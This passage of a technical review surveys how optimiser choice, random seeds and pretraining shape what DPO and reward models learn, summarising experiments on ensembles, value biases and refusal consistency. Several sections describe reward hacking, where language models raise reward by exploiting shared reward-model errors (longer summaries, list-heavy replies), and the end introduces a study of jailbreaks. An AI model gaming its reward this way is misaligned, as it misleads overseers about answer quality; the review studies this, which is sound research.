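where Aᵢ(T) is the sum over time of σ(−mᵢ). A pair that the model fits early stops adding to its total, while a difficult pair continues to add to it. If the pairs are separable, the theorem for gradient descent applies, and Δθ tends to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the support pairs. Sasaki and Sato use this to explain why DPO changes few weights. It also follows that β has no influence on the limiting direction, because it multiplies every Φᵢ by the same number.

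The linear approximation could fail in a real model, and training could stop long before the limit, so Sasaki and Sato tested for signs of the predicted concentration. They measured the share of the total weight A held by the top tenth of the pairs, which would be 10% if the weight were spread evenly. They used 1,000 pairs, from HH-RLHF for the two GPT-2 models (124 and 355 million parameters) and from UltraFeedback for the larger models.

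| Model | After epoch 1 | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The GPT-2 figures suggest that DPO training normally stops far from the limit. In the limit, the support pairs would hold almost all of the weight. For a smaller set of 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato calculate that the linearised model has at most 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium. DPO usually runs for a few epochs, but even after 1,000 the top tenth of pairs held only 40 to 44% of the weight. After one epoch the weight was almost even, so the formula puts Δθ close to the plain average of the Φᵢ, like the (1, 0.35) at the start of the two-pair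 example.

The larger models concentrated much faster, reaching 44 to 52% in three epochs, so concentration on difficult pairs can be substantial within an ordinary DPO run. This is consistent with what the theorem predicts but does not establish it. Because Aᵢ depends only on the margins, any training procedure that fits some pairs sooner than others will produce concentration.

The larger gap concerns the optimiser, because the formula for Δθ holds for gradient descent and Sasaki and Sato do not say which optimiser they used. If it was AdamW, as is usual for language models, the weights Aᵢ no longer determine the change in the model, and the Euclidean theorem does not apply. They could test this directly by comparing the actual Δθ with the Euclidean and max-norm maximum-margin directions, but they report no such comparison. Their results support the claim that a minority of pairs comes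 to dominate the DPO loss, but do not establish that real DPO runs approach the Euclidean maximum-margin solution.

They also acknowledge that the linear approximation may not hold throughout a large model's training. Over 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs, GPT-2 Medium's average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. The margin between them grew, as the theory requires, while both kinds of answer became less likely.

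### Comparisons that remove the choice

More data of the same kind would not make gradient descent and Adam converge to the same direction. Adding a thousand pairs in which the chosen answer is 1 unit more accurate and 0.2 to 3 units longer would leave the Euclidean maximum-margin direction at (1, 0.2) and the max-norm one at (1, 1). But adding a single pair in which judges prefer an answer that is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units shorter, a difference of (1, −2), would change the maximum-margin direction to (1, 0) under both norms.

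A tie has the same effect. Suppose that two answers are equally good and differ only in length, by 1 unit, so that their difference is (0, 1). Enter the pair twice, once with each answer marked as chosen. Its contribution to the loss is

log(1 + e^(−w₂)) + log(1 + e^(w₂)),

which is lowest at w₂ = 0 and rises on both sides. The original pair still pushes the length weight upwards, with a force of 0.2σ(−m), but that force fades as the margin grows. At a margin of 2 the two forces balance at a length weight of about 0.05, and at a margin of 4 at about 0.007. In the limit the length weight is zero while the accuracy weight keeps growing.

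Adam's first steps still go along (1, 1), because the gradients from the two copies of the tie cancel when w₂ is zero. With small steps and no momentum, the length weight starts to fall after reaching about 0.18, and if the learning rate decays, Adam settles at the same balance as gradient descent. Both models then prefer the accurate answer in the new pair. The tie also removes the influence of a random start, since it pulls any initial length weight back to zero.

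Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose this as a training method. They divide the features of an answer into causal ones, which make it better, and spurious ones, which merely accompany better answers in the training data. Their theory treats the policy as linear in those features, which makes DPO a logistic regression on feature differences, and assumes that margins stay small. The weights θ, measured relative to the reference model, then satisfy

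Σθ = (2/β)μ,

where μ is the average feature difference and Σ is the average of its products with itself. For the single pair (1, 0.2), Σ has entries 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04. Its determinant is 1 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0, so the equation has infinitely many solutions. A tie adds to the entry for length alone, which makes the determinant positive and the solution unique.

Moya and colleagues mostly study the case where the solution is unique from the start. Even then, the solution usually gives weight to the spurious features, either because chosen answers have more of them on average or because they are correlated with the causal features. More data from the same source doesn't help. Any optimiser that reached the optimum would learn the same dependence, so it is not solver bias. Adding ties reduces the dependence because spurious weights raise the loss on tied pairs. Under simple assumptions,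 Moya and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the training pairs are ties, and the spurious features vary five times as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the spurious weights fall to at most 37.5% of their former size.

Their test on a large language model used invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while attributes such as lobby size and year of renovation only correlated with quality in the training data. They trained one model by ordinary DPO and another with ties added, and tested both on three sets of pairs.

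| Test data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties did not hurt performance on familiar data, and they recovered most of the performance lost when the correlations were reversed. In a smaller neural network with hidden features, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit appeared only with enough training data.

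These experiments varied the data but not the optimiser, so they support the idea that ties weaken spurious features but do not test whether ties make models trained with different optimisers agree. The hotel data also suit the method unusually well, because the experimenters knew which attributes were irrelevant and could choose ties that differed strongly in them. The labels on ties must also go in both directions, because if the longer answer always won, the model would learn to favour length. Moya and colleagues regard how to construct ties systematically at scale as an open problem.

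## Twenty-five reward models trained on the same preferences

In the two-weight example, a random starting point could reverse the ranking of a new pair. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for a similar effect in real reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, changing only the random seeds. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on answers like those in the training data. They disagreed much more about the answers a language model gives when it is optimised for one of them.

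### An earlier negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022) had already tried to use such disagreement in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and disagreement among its members suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Gleave and Irving hoped to save labelling effort by asking people only about the comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed most. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random output layer. Gleave and Irving then fine-tuned all of each member's weights on a different random half of a set of summary comparisons.

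The program drew 16 comparisons at a time and kept the most disputed one, until it had 4,096. Reward models trained on this selection were no more accurate than those trained on a random selection.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human judges with a reward model trained on all the human labels, so they knew the correct preference probability for every pair. An ensemble's disagreement about a pair was only weakly correlated with its error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three and peaked at 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models instead.

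### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

Eisenstein and colleagues could test this suspicion because they did the pretraining themselves. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch using T5, an older family of Google language models. The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and, because no run got through the whole corpus, which web text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different post-training seeds.

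Two of the three tasks use preference pairs: summaries of Reddit posts and an assistant's replies in a conversation. The third, factual consistency in news summaries, uses single labelled examples, so it isn't strictly preference training.

The Bradley-Terry model does not determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores, so on the two preference tasks they also added a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. Without this penalty, taking the lowest or the middle score of a group of models would be meaningless.

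The table gives the average accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data, with the standard deviation between them.

| Parameters | Summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 86.7 ± 0.9% |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 88.3 ± 1.2% |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 91.3 ± 0.5% |

These figures alone give a developer no reason to prefer one seed to another, but equally accurate models can still disagree. Two models that are each wrong on 28.6% of pairs could make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 57.2% of pairs.

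### How selection brings out disagreement

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick and then had the others score its choice. These are the average scores for summaries at the largest size:

| Answers to choose from | Selecting model | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
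|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Each score has a part that all the models share and a part specific to one model. Picking the answer with the highest score favours answers for which the selecting model's specific part happens to be large, and that part doesn't raise the other models' scores. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every model, the gain in another model's score should be a fixed fraction of the gain in the selecting model's score, equal to the correlation between their scores.

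The figures fit this well. At n = 4, 16 and 64, models from other pretraining runs register 76% of the gain, and models from the same run register 89%. The gap in points still widens as selection becomes stricter, from 0.27 at n = 4 to 0.53 at n = 64 for models from other pretraining runs.

The models' choices differ more than the scores do. When choosing among 16 summaries, two of the largest models from different pretraining runs picked the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. For assistant replies, they agreed 44% of the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, 57% of the time on summaries and 55% on replies. Many of the 16 answers must be close in quality, so picking a different one is often harmless, which is consistent with the moderate gaps in score.

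Agreement did not increase with model size. For summaries, agreement between models from the same pretraining run fell from 70% at 220 million parameters to 57% at 3 billion, although accuracy rose. The post-training seed therefore had more influence on the choice of summary in the larger models.

Reinforcement learning can move answers further from the original language model than best-of-n selection can. Best-of-n selection picks from answers the language model has written, and its KL divergence from that model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 for n = 64. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, and in these experiments it reached much higher divergences.

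Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the language model being trained and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. They conclude that the trained language model becomes closely fitted to the one reward model that supplied its rewards.

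The correlation may fall partly because training makes all five summaries similarly good. The reward models then have smaller differences in quality to rank by, so their correlation drops even if none of them makes larger errors than before. This can't explain why a different pretraining seed lowers the correlation, because both groups of reward models ranked the same summaries.

### Averaging the scores

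When models make different errors, averaging their scores cancels some of the error. Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The models in a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretraining run but use different post-training seeds, while those in a pretraining ensemble each come from a different pretraining run. They combined the five scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last two are conservative because they lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it.

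As a rough estimate, the 76% and 89% above imply that about 76% of the variance in a score is common to all the models, 13% comes from the pretraining run and 11% from the fine-tuning run. Averaging five fine-tuning runs from the same pretraining run reduces only the 11%, so about 15 points of unshared variance remain (13 + 11/5). Averaging five models from different pretraining runs reduces both parts and leaves about 5 points (24/5).

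The results have the expected order. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model rated the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the same language model. Each answer was selected from 64 summaries or 32 replies, using the mean as the combined score.

| Task and size | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
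| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, five models of 770 million parameters from different pretraining runs together did about as well as a single model of 3 billion parameters. The choice between the mean, the median and the cautious combinations made little difference.

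In reinforcement learning, the benefit depends on how far the KL penalty lets the language model move from its starting point. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for summaries the language model wrote after training with 770-million-parameter reward models. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

| β | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
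| 0.5 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

With a strong penalty, the seeds make no difference. With the weakest penalty, the single reward model and the fine-tuning ensemble lead to worse summaries than at β = 0.03, even though the language model is freer to raise its reward. This is reward hacking, in which the language model gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. The pretraining ensemble still improves between these two settings, but not when its members are small. With 220 million parameters each, its result falls from −0.34 to −0.82.

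The judge in both tables was trained on the same preferences as the models it judges, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models, prompting PaLM 2, a general language model, to choose the better answer. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles in best-of-n selection. The advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ensembles was significant for summaries but not for replies. PaLM 2's judgments also showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's had.

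These results support Gleave and Irving's explanation. Fine-tuning starts from features the model learned in pretraining, so five runs from one starting model probably rely on many of the same features. Avoiding this overlap is expensive because a developer has to pretrain five models to get one ensemble.

### A more favourable result with synthetic judges

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using only fine-tuning ensembles. Their five reward models were trained on the same data with the same settings, and the seed changed only the output layer's initial weights and the order of the data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, both for labelling the training pairs and for the final evaluation of the answers. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the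 labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. Two cautious ways of combining the scores, taking the minimum or taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance, showed no reward hacking. The plain mean showed some when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent the score from declining. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the final score.

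The experimental design may explain much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used the large reward model as the standard for a good answer, so if it overvalues length and every small model learns to do the same, the shared bias will not show up as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and examined the answers themselves. They also trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped most runs after a fixed 3,000 steps, when further training might have led the language model to exploit more errors.

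### Errors that every seed repeats

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the answers after reinforcement learning with those in the original preference data and found five habits that even pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

- The assistant put about half of its replies in the form of a list. In the preference data, about 8% of the answers had that form, among chosen and rejected ones alike.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
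- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- The same news summaries left out more of the numbers.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the members of an ensemble make. In the two-weight example, averaging over many seeds would remove the random component s, which training on the pair doesn't change. It would leave the length weight learned from the data, which with Adam is as large as the accuracy weight. An ensemble of Adam runs would therefore prefer the longer, less accurate answer, and its members would hardly disagree. Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Coste and colleagues varied the optimiser within an ensemble, so their results don't show whether mixing optimisers would help.

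Some of the five habits are easier to explain than others. Chosen Reddit summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more than rejected ones, so the reward models had a weak pattern to exaggerate. But lists were no more common among chosen replies than rejected ones. Only three of the five reward models, when used alone, led the assistant to write lists about half the time, and the mean of all five had the same effect.

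Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a general reason for the failures. The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the training data lie. Reinforcement learning can take the language model far from that boundary, to answers where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, and their low disagreement then wrongly suggests that the rewards are reliable.

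Later theory also distinguishes errors peculiar to one model from errors the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the true reward obtained with an ensemble of n models approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√n. If the members share a bias, training still converges, but to the policy that is best under the biased reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that using different seeds, or even different models, does not guarantee different errors in the region that optimisation reaches.

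### Ten output layers on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much the scores of ten reward models differ on the same answer. Training ten complete models would have taken a lot of compute, so they trained one model with ten output layers, or heads. They started with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, gave it a single head and trained it on a mixture of public preference datasets until the loss reached 0.3. They then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the model and trained the ten heads together for half an epoch. Each head has 2,048 weights, so this second stage adjusted 20,480 of the network's roughly two billion weights.

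They then scored the preferred answers in four parts of RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. The variance of the ten scores for an answer averaged more than 4 in each part, or a standard deviation of about 2. This spread looks large, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a score difference of 2 between two answers means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

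The heads differ by more than the constants that an arbitrary reward scale allows. To check this, Banerjee and colleagues also computed the variance of the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer, where such constants cancel, and found that it was substantial too.

The check doesn't cover differences in scale, though. If three heads give a pair margins of 2, 4 and 6, the variance is 4 even though they all pick the same answer. For pairs that a model can fit perfectly, no scale minimises the loss, so heads with different starting weights could well end up with different scales. Banerjee and colleagues do not report the share of pairs on which the heads pick different answers, which would show whether they disagree about more than scale.

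A second objection is that Banerjee and colleagues describe their ten reward models as independently trained, but the ten are heads on a shared network. The heads are trained on the same pairs in the same order and use the same frozen features. Apart from the first head's longer training, they differ only in their initial weights. Separately trained networks would probably disagree in more ways. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions a comparison in which an ensemble of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads on a shared network.

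But the design could also exaggerate disagreement, because the heads may not have moved far from their random start. AdamW changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ a weight can move about 0.02 over 2,060 steps. By default, PyTorch draws the initial weights for a layer of this width from between −0.022 and 0.022. If Banerjee and colleagues started from values of about that size, much of the spread may be left over from initialisation. Pukdee and colleagues, who also trained linear layers on frozen features, found that accuracy hardly varied between seeds.

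*RewardUQ* (2026) describes an ensemble of the same design, with small networks on shared features and two extra penalties that control both problems. One penalty keeps the scores centred, which removes the arbitrary constants. The other holds each head near its random initial weights so that the heads stay different. The spread of such an ensemble then depends partly on a coefficient the experimenter chose, and it needs checking against actual errors before anyone can read it as a measure of uncertainty.

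### Training that avoids disputed answers

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to make reinforcement learning more cautious. They keep the usual penalised objective but replace the reward with the mean score r̄ of the heads and multiply the penalty for each answer by the variance σ² of its scores. Training then maximises the average of

r̄(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The penalty for raising an answer's probability is now larger if the heads disagree about it. Suppose two answers start equally likely, their mean scores are 3 and 2, their variances are 4 and 1, and β = 1. Ordinary training would give the first answer a probability of 73%, but the variance-aware objective gives it 33% because its higher score is less certain.

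Banerjee and colleagues state that the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̄/(βσ²)). This can't be exactly right, because adding the same constant to every reward changes the policy the formula gives but not the best policy for their objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives π_ref · exp((r̄ − μ)/(βσ²)) up to a constant factor, where μ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The general idea still holds, and the 33% above comes from the corrected formula.

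To test the method, they trained GPT-2 80 times with ordinary reinforcement learning and 80 times with the variance-aware kind, using the ten heads as the reward model. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. They set the base penalty to 0.2 in the ordinary runs and 0.05 in the variance-aware runs so that both kinds of run would move about equally far from the reference model.

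| | Ordinary | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the 80 runs | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Runs that ended below the reference model | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average score is within the noise, but the results varied much less from run to run, and far fewer runs left the model worse than before. This reliability is useful to a developer who can do only one run.

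Banerjee and colleagues report similar gains for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, with variance ratios between 2.5 and 9. In those experiments, however, they asked a large language model for a range of plausible scores and derived the variance from the width of the range. Only the GPT-2 experiment concerns disagreement between reward models trained on the same preferences.

That experiment doesn't show whether the variances identify the answers that call for caution. A run with the same variances shuffled among the answers would have tested this. The accompanying theorem, that the method lowers the risk of ending below the reference model, assumes that the errors in the rewards are independent and average to zero. The shared error patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found break this assumption, and a penalty based on disagreement can't guard against an error that all the heads share.

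### Where the seed shows up in a benchmark

More recently, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward models vary from run to run, using a larger model. Their paper, *ActiveUltraFeedback*, is mainly about how to choose which answers to compare. They trained the reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with low-rank adapters and AdamW, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a later and harder version of the benchmark.

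The researchers trained five reward models with different seeds and five more with the seed fixed at 42. Runs with the same seed still differ because parallel processors add numbers in varying order and rounding errors accumulate. The second group shows how much variation this alone causes. The table gives the average improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation across five runs.

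| Category | Five seeds | Seed 42, five times |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.344 ± 0.019 | 0.363 ± 0.005 |
| Focus | 0.495 ± 0.029 | 0.444 ± 0.006 |
| Mathematics | 0.145 ± 0.030 | 0.145 ± 0.007 |
| Precise instructions | 0.095 ± 0.031 | 0.128 ± 0.007 |
| Safety | 0.453 ± 0.036 | 0.546 ± 0.006 |
| Ties | 0.253 ± 0.072 | 0.252 ± 0.008 |
| Overall | 0.298 ± 0.011 | 0.292 ± 0.004 |

In every category, changing the seed produced about four to nine times as much variation as repeating the same seed, so rounding errors cannot explain most of the differences between seeds. The spread was largest for ties, a category that tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality. A standard deviation from five runs is imprecise, and the true value could be more than twice as large, but the difference for ties is too big to be sampling error.

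The overall score hides most of this variation because a seed that does badly in one category may do well in another. The standard deviation of the overall score across seeds is 0.011, smaller than that of any single category. Someone who compared these models only by overall score would conclude, as with the 25 T5 models, that the seed hardly matters, even though it can noticeably change how well a reward model does on safety.

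Seed 42 seems to have produced a model that is reliably better than average on safety and worse on focus. This is less certain than the difference in spread, because the six category averages for seed 42 come to 0.313, not the 0.292 that Melikidze and colleagues report, so at least one number in that column must be wrong.

The experiment doesn't identify which random choice is responsible, because in this kind of training a new seed simultaneously changes the initial output layer, the random part of the adapter and the order of the pairs. All ten runs also started from the same pretrained model, so the figures don't include the effect of changing the pretraining seed, which mattered more than the post-training seed in the T5 experiments.

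## The same preference data on different starting models

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons still has to choose a model to train on them. In the T5 experiments, reward models disagreed when only the pretraining seed changed. Finished models from different companies also differ in their pretraining data, size and design, so what they learn from the same comparisons could differ even more.

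### One-word answers from ten reward models

A reward model can score any text, so an experimenter can choose a question with a one-word answer and score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as a reply. In 2025 Brian Christian and colleagues did this with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, starting one from Gemma, Google's family of open models, and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

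Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how general this difference is across ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used a word list that psychologists had compiled to study human values. Its agency words concern individual goals, like "success" and "freedom", and its communion words concern relationships, like "love" and "family". Each reward model ranked 263 words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

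When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so it is unlikely that each family simply gives high scores to certain words whatever the question.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the average ranks of the two families differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ranks were normally distributed with equal spread, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The families therefore overlap a great deal. The difference is easier to see near the top of the ranking, where the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency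 words.

The ten models differ in more than model family. Several developers trained them on different data, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models that such reward models start from.

Llama 3.2 3B again favoured agency nouns and Gemma 2 2B communion nouns in the probabilities they assigned after the same 54 prompts. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been through pretraining, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

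Christian and colleagues also turned the pair of language models into a reward model, using the relation between rewards and probabilities that underlies DPO. If Gemma is the reference model and Llama is the result of training it, then log(π_Llama/π_Gemma) is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Rare tokens distort this measure. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ in Llama and 10⁻¹² in Gemma gets a log ratio of 6.9, although either model would almost never write it. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities.

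For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. In a repeat of the comparison across 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size. These results cover only one prompt and two words, but they make it unlikely that the sizes of the ten reward models explain the contrast between the families.

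### Identical training on Llama and Gemma

To hold the preference data fixed, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons for two epochs, with the Bradley-Terry loss, AdamW, low-rank adapters of rank 32 and the same learning rate. The main run used about 77,000 comparisons from a public collection called Skywork. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the word list again.

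The gap between the two models was widest at the first of these checkpoints. Over the next few thousand steps, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words like "families". The rankings of both kinds of word levelled off about a third of the way through the run, but a gap between the models remained.

More comparisons shrank the gap further. Christian and colleagues trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection and found that mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the comparisons had little effect. Larger datasets also meant longer training, from about 1,600 steps for the smallest to about 13,000 for the largest, so these runs do not separate the effect of new comparisons from that of extra steps. The levelling off in the Skywork run suggests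 that extra steps on the same data would not have been enough.

Even 100,000 pairs did not always close the gap between reward models built on different starting models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from a third family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained at the largest data size. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method includes a penalty that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, and this penalty may also preserve the model's other tendencies.

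One-word answers are a severe test because they are out-of-distribution for these reward models. Ordinary preference pairs contain much longer answers, so they constrain the scores of single words only indirectly, through features that short and long answers share. Two reward models could therefore differ widely on single words and still agree on most ordinary pairs. However, Christian and colleagues point out that their earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

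The reported results also come from a single run for each combination of starting model and dataset, with fixed seeds, so the size of any one gap includes an unknown amount of run-to-run variation. A lucky seed is very unlikely to produce the same contrast in ten public reward models and in the language models they were built from. But Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, architecture, vocabulary and instruction tuning, and the experiment cannot show which of these is responsible.

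### One pretraining run, several starting models

Research on reward model accuracy separates the effects of pretraining from those of later fine-tuning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from various starting models on the same two sets of comparisons, about 350,000 pairs in total. The table gives benchmark scores in percent for the best run from each starting model. Tulu 3 is a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama 3.1.

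| Starting model | Overall | Mathematics | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

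All four Llama and Tulu models descend from one pretraining run, yet their overall scores span 8 points, so the difference must come from what developers did between pretraining and reward modelling. In mathematics, however, the model family matters more than the training stage, and both Qwen models score higher than all four Llama and Tulu models.

The comparison is not strictly controlled, because each score is the best of several runs with different settings and seeds. Still, the 8-point difference is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.1 points between seeds that *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports for the overall score on this benchmark.

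Reward models also favour text from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues used reward models to score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama, for instance, ranked Llama's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, and this held whichever preference dataset they were trained on.

The match between the reward model and the model being trained also matters in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the supervised Tulu model. Reward models built from models outside the Tulu line often failed to improve it, even when they scored well on the benchmark.

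### Which requests 150 models refuse

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the pretraining run by testing whether two models with the same pretraining data and safety training refuse the same requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

The starting models came from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. It covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filtering. Each recipe has three pretraining runs that differ only in the pretraining seed. At the main size, every model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

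Chang and colleagues gave all 75 pretrained models the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 866,000 examples, followed by DPO on about 378,000 preference pairs. They did this with two post-training seeds for each model, which produced 150 models. The post-training seed determined only the order of the examples, because they trained all the weights and used no dropout.

Each model then answered each of 3,212 prompts requesting harmful help 20 times, and another language model judged which answers were refusals. This gave each model a refusal rate for every prompt. To compare two models, Chang and colleagues computed the correlation between their refusal rates across the prompts. A high correlation means that the prompts one model refuses more often tend to be those the other refuses more often, but one model may still have a higher refusal rate overall.

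### Removing the sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The observed rates of two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1, so Chang and colleagues estimated how much of the shortfall came from sampling.

They first divided each model's 20 answers to a prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the refusal rates from the two sets. Suppose this correlation is h = 0.896. Rates based on all 20 answers are more reliable than rates based on ten, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates their reliability as

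ρ = 2h/(1 + h) = 1.792/1.896 = 0.945.

This is the correlation one would expect between two separate sets of 20 answers from the same model. The correlation r between models a and b is then divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r/√(ρₐρ_b).

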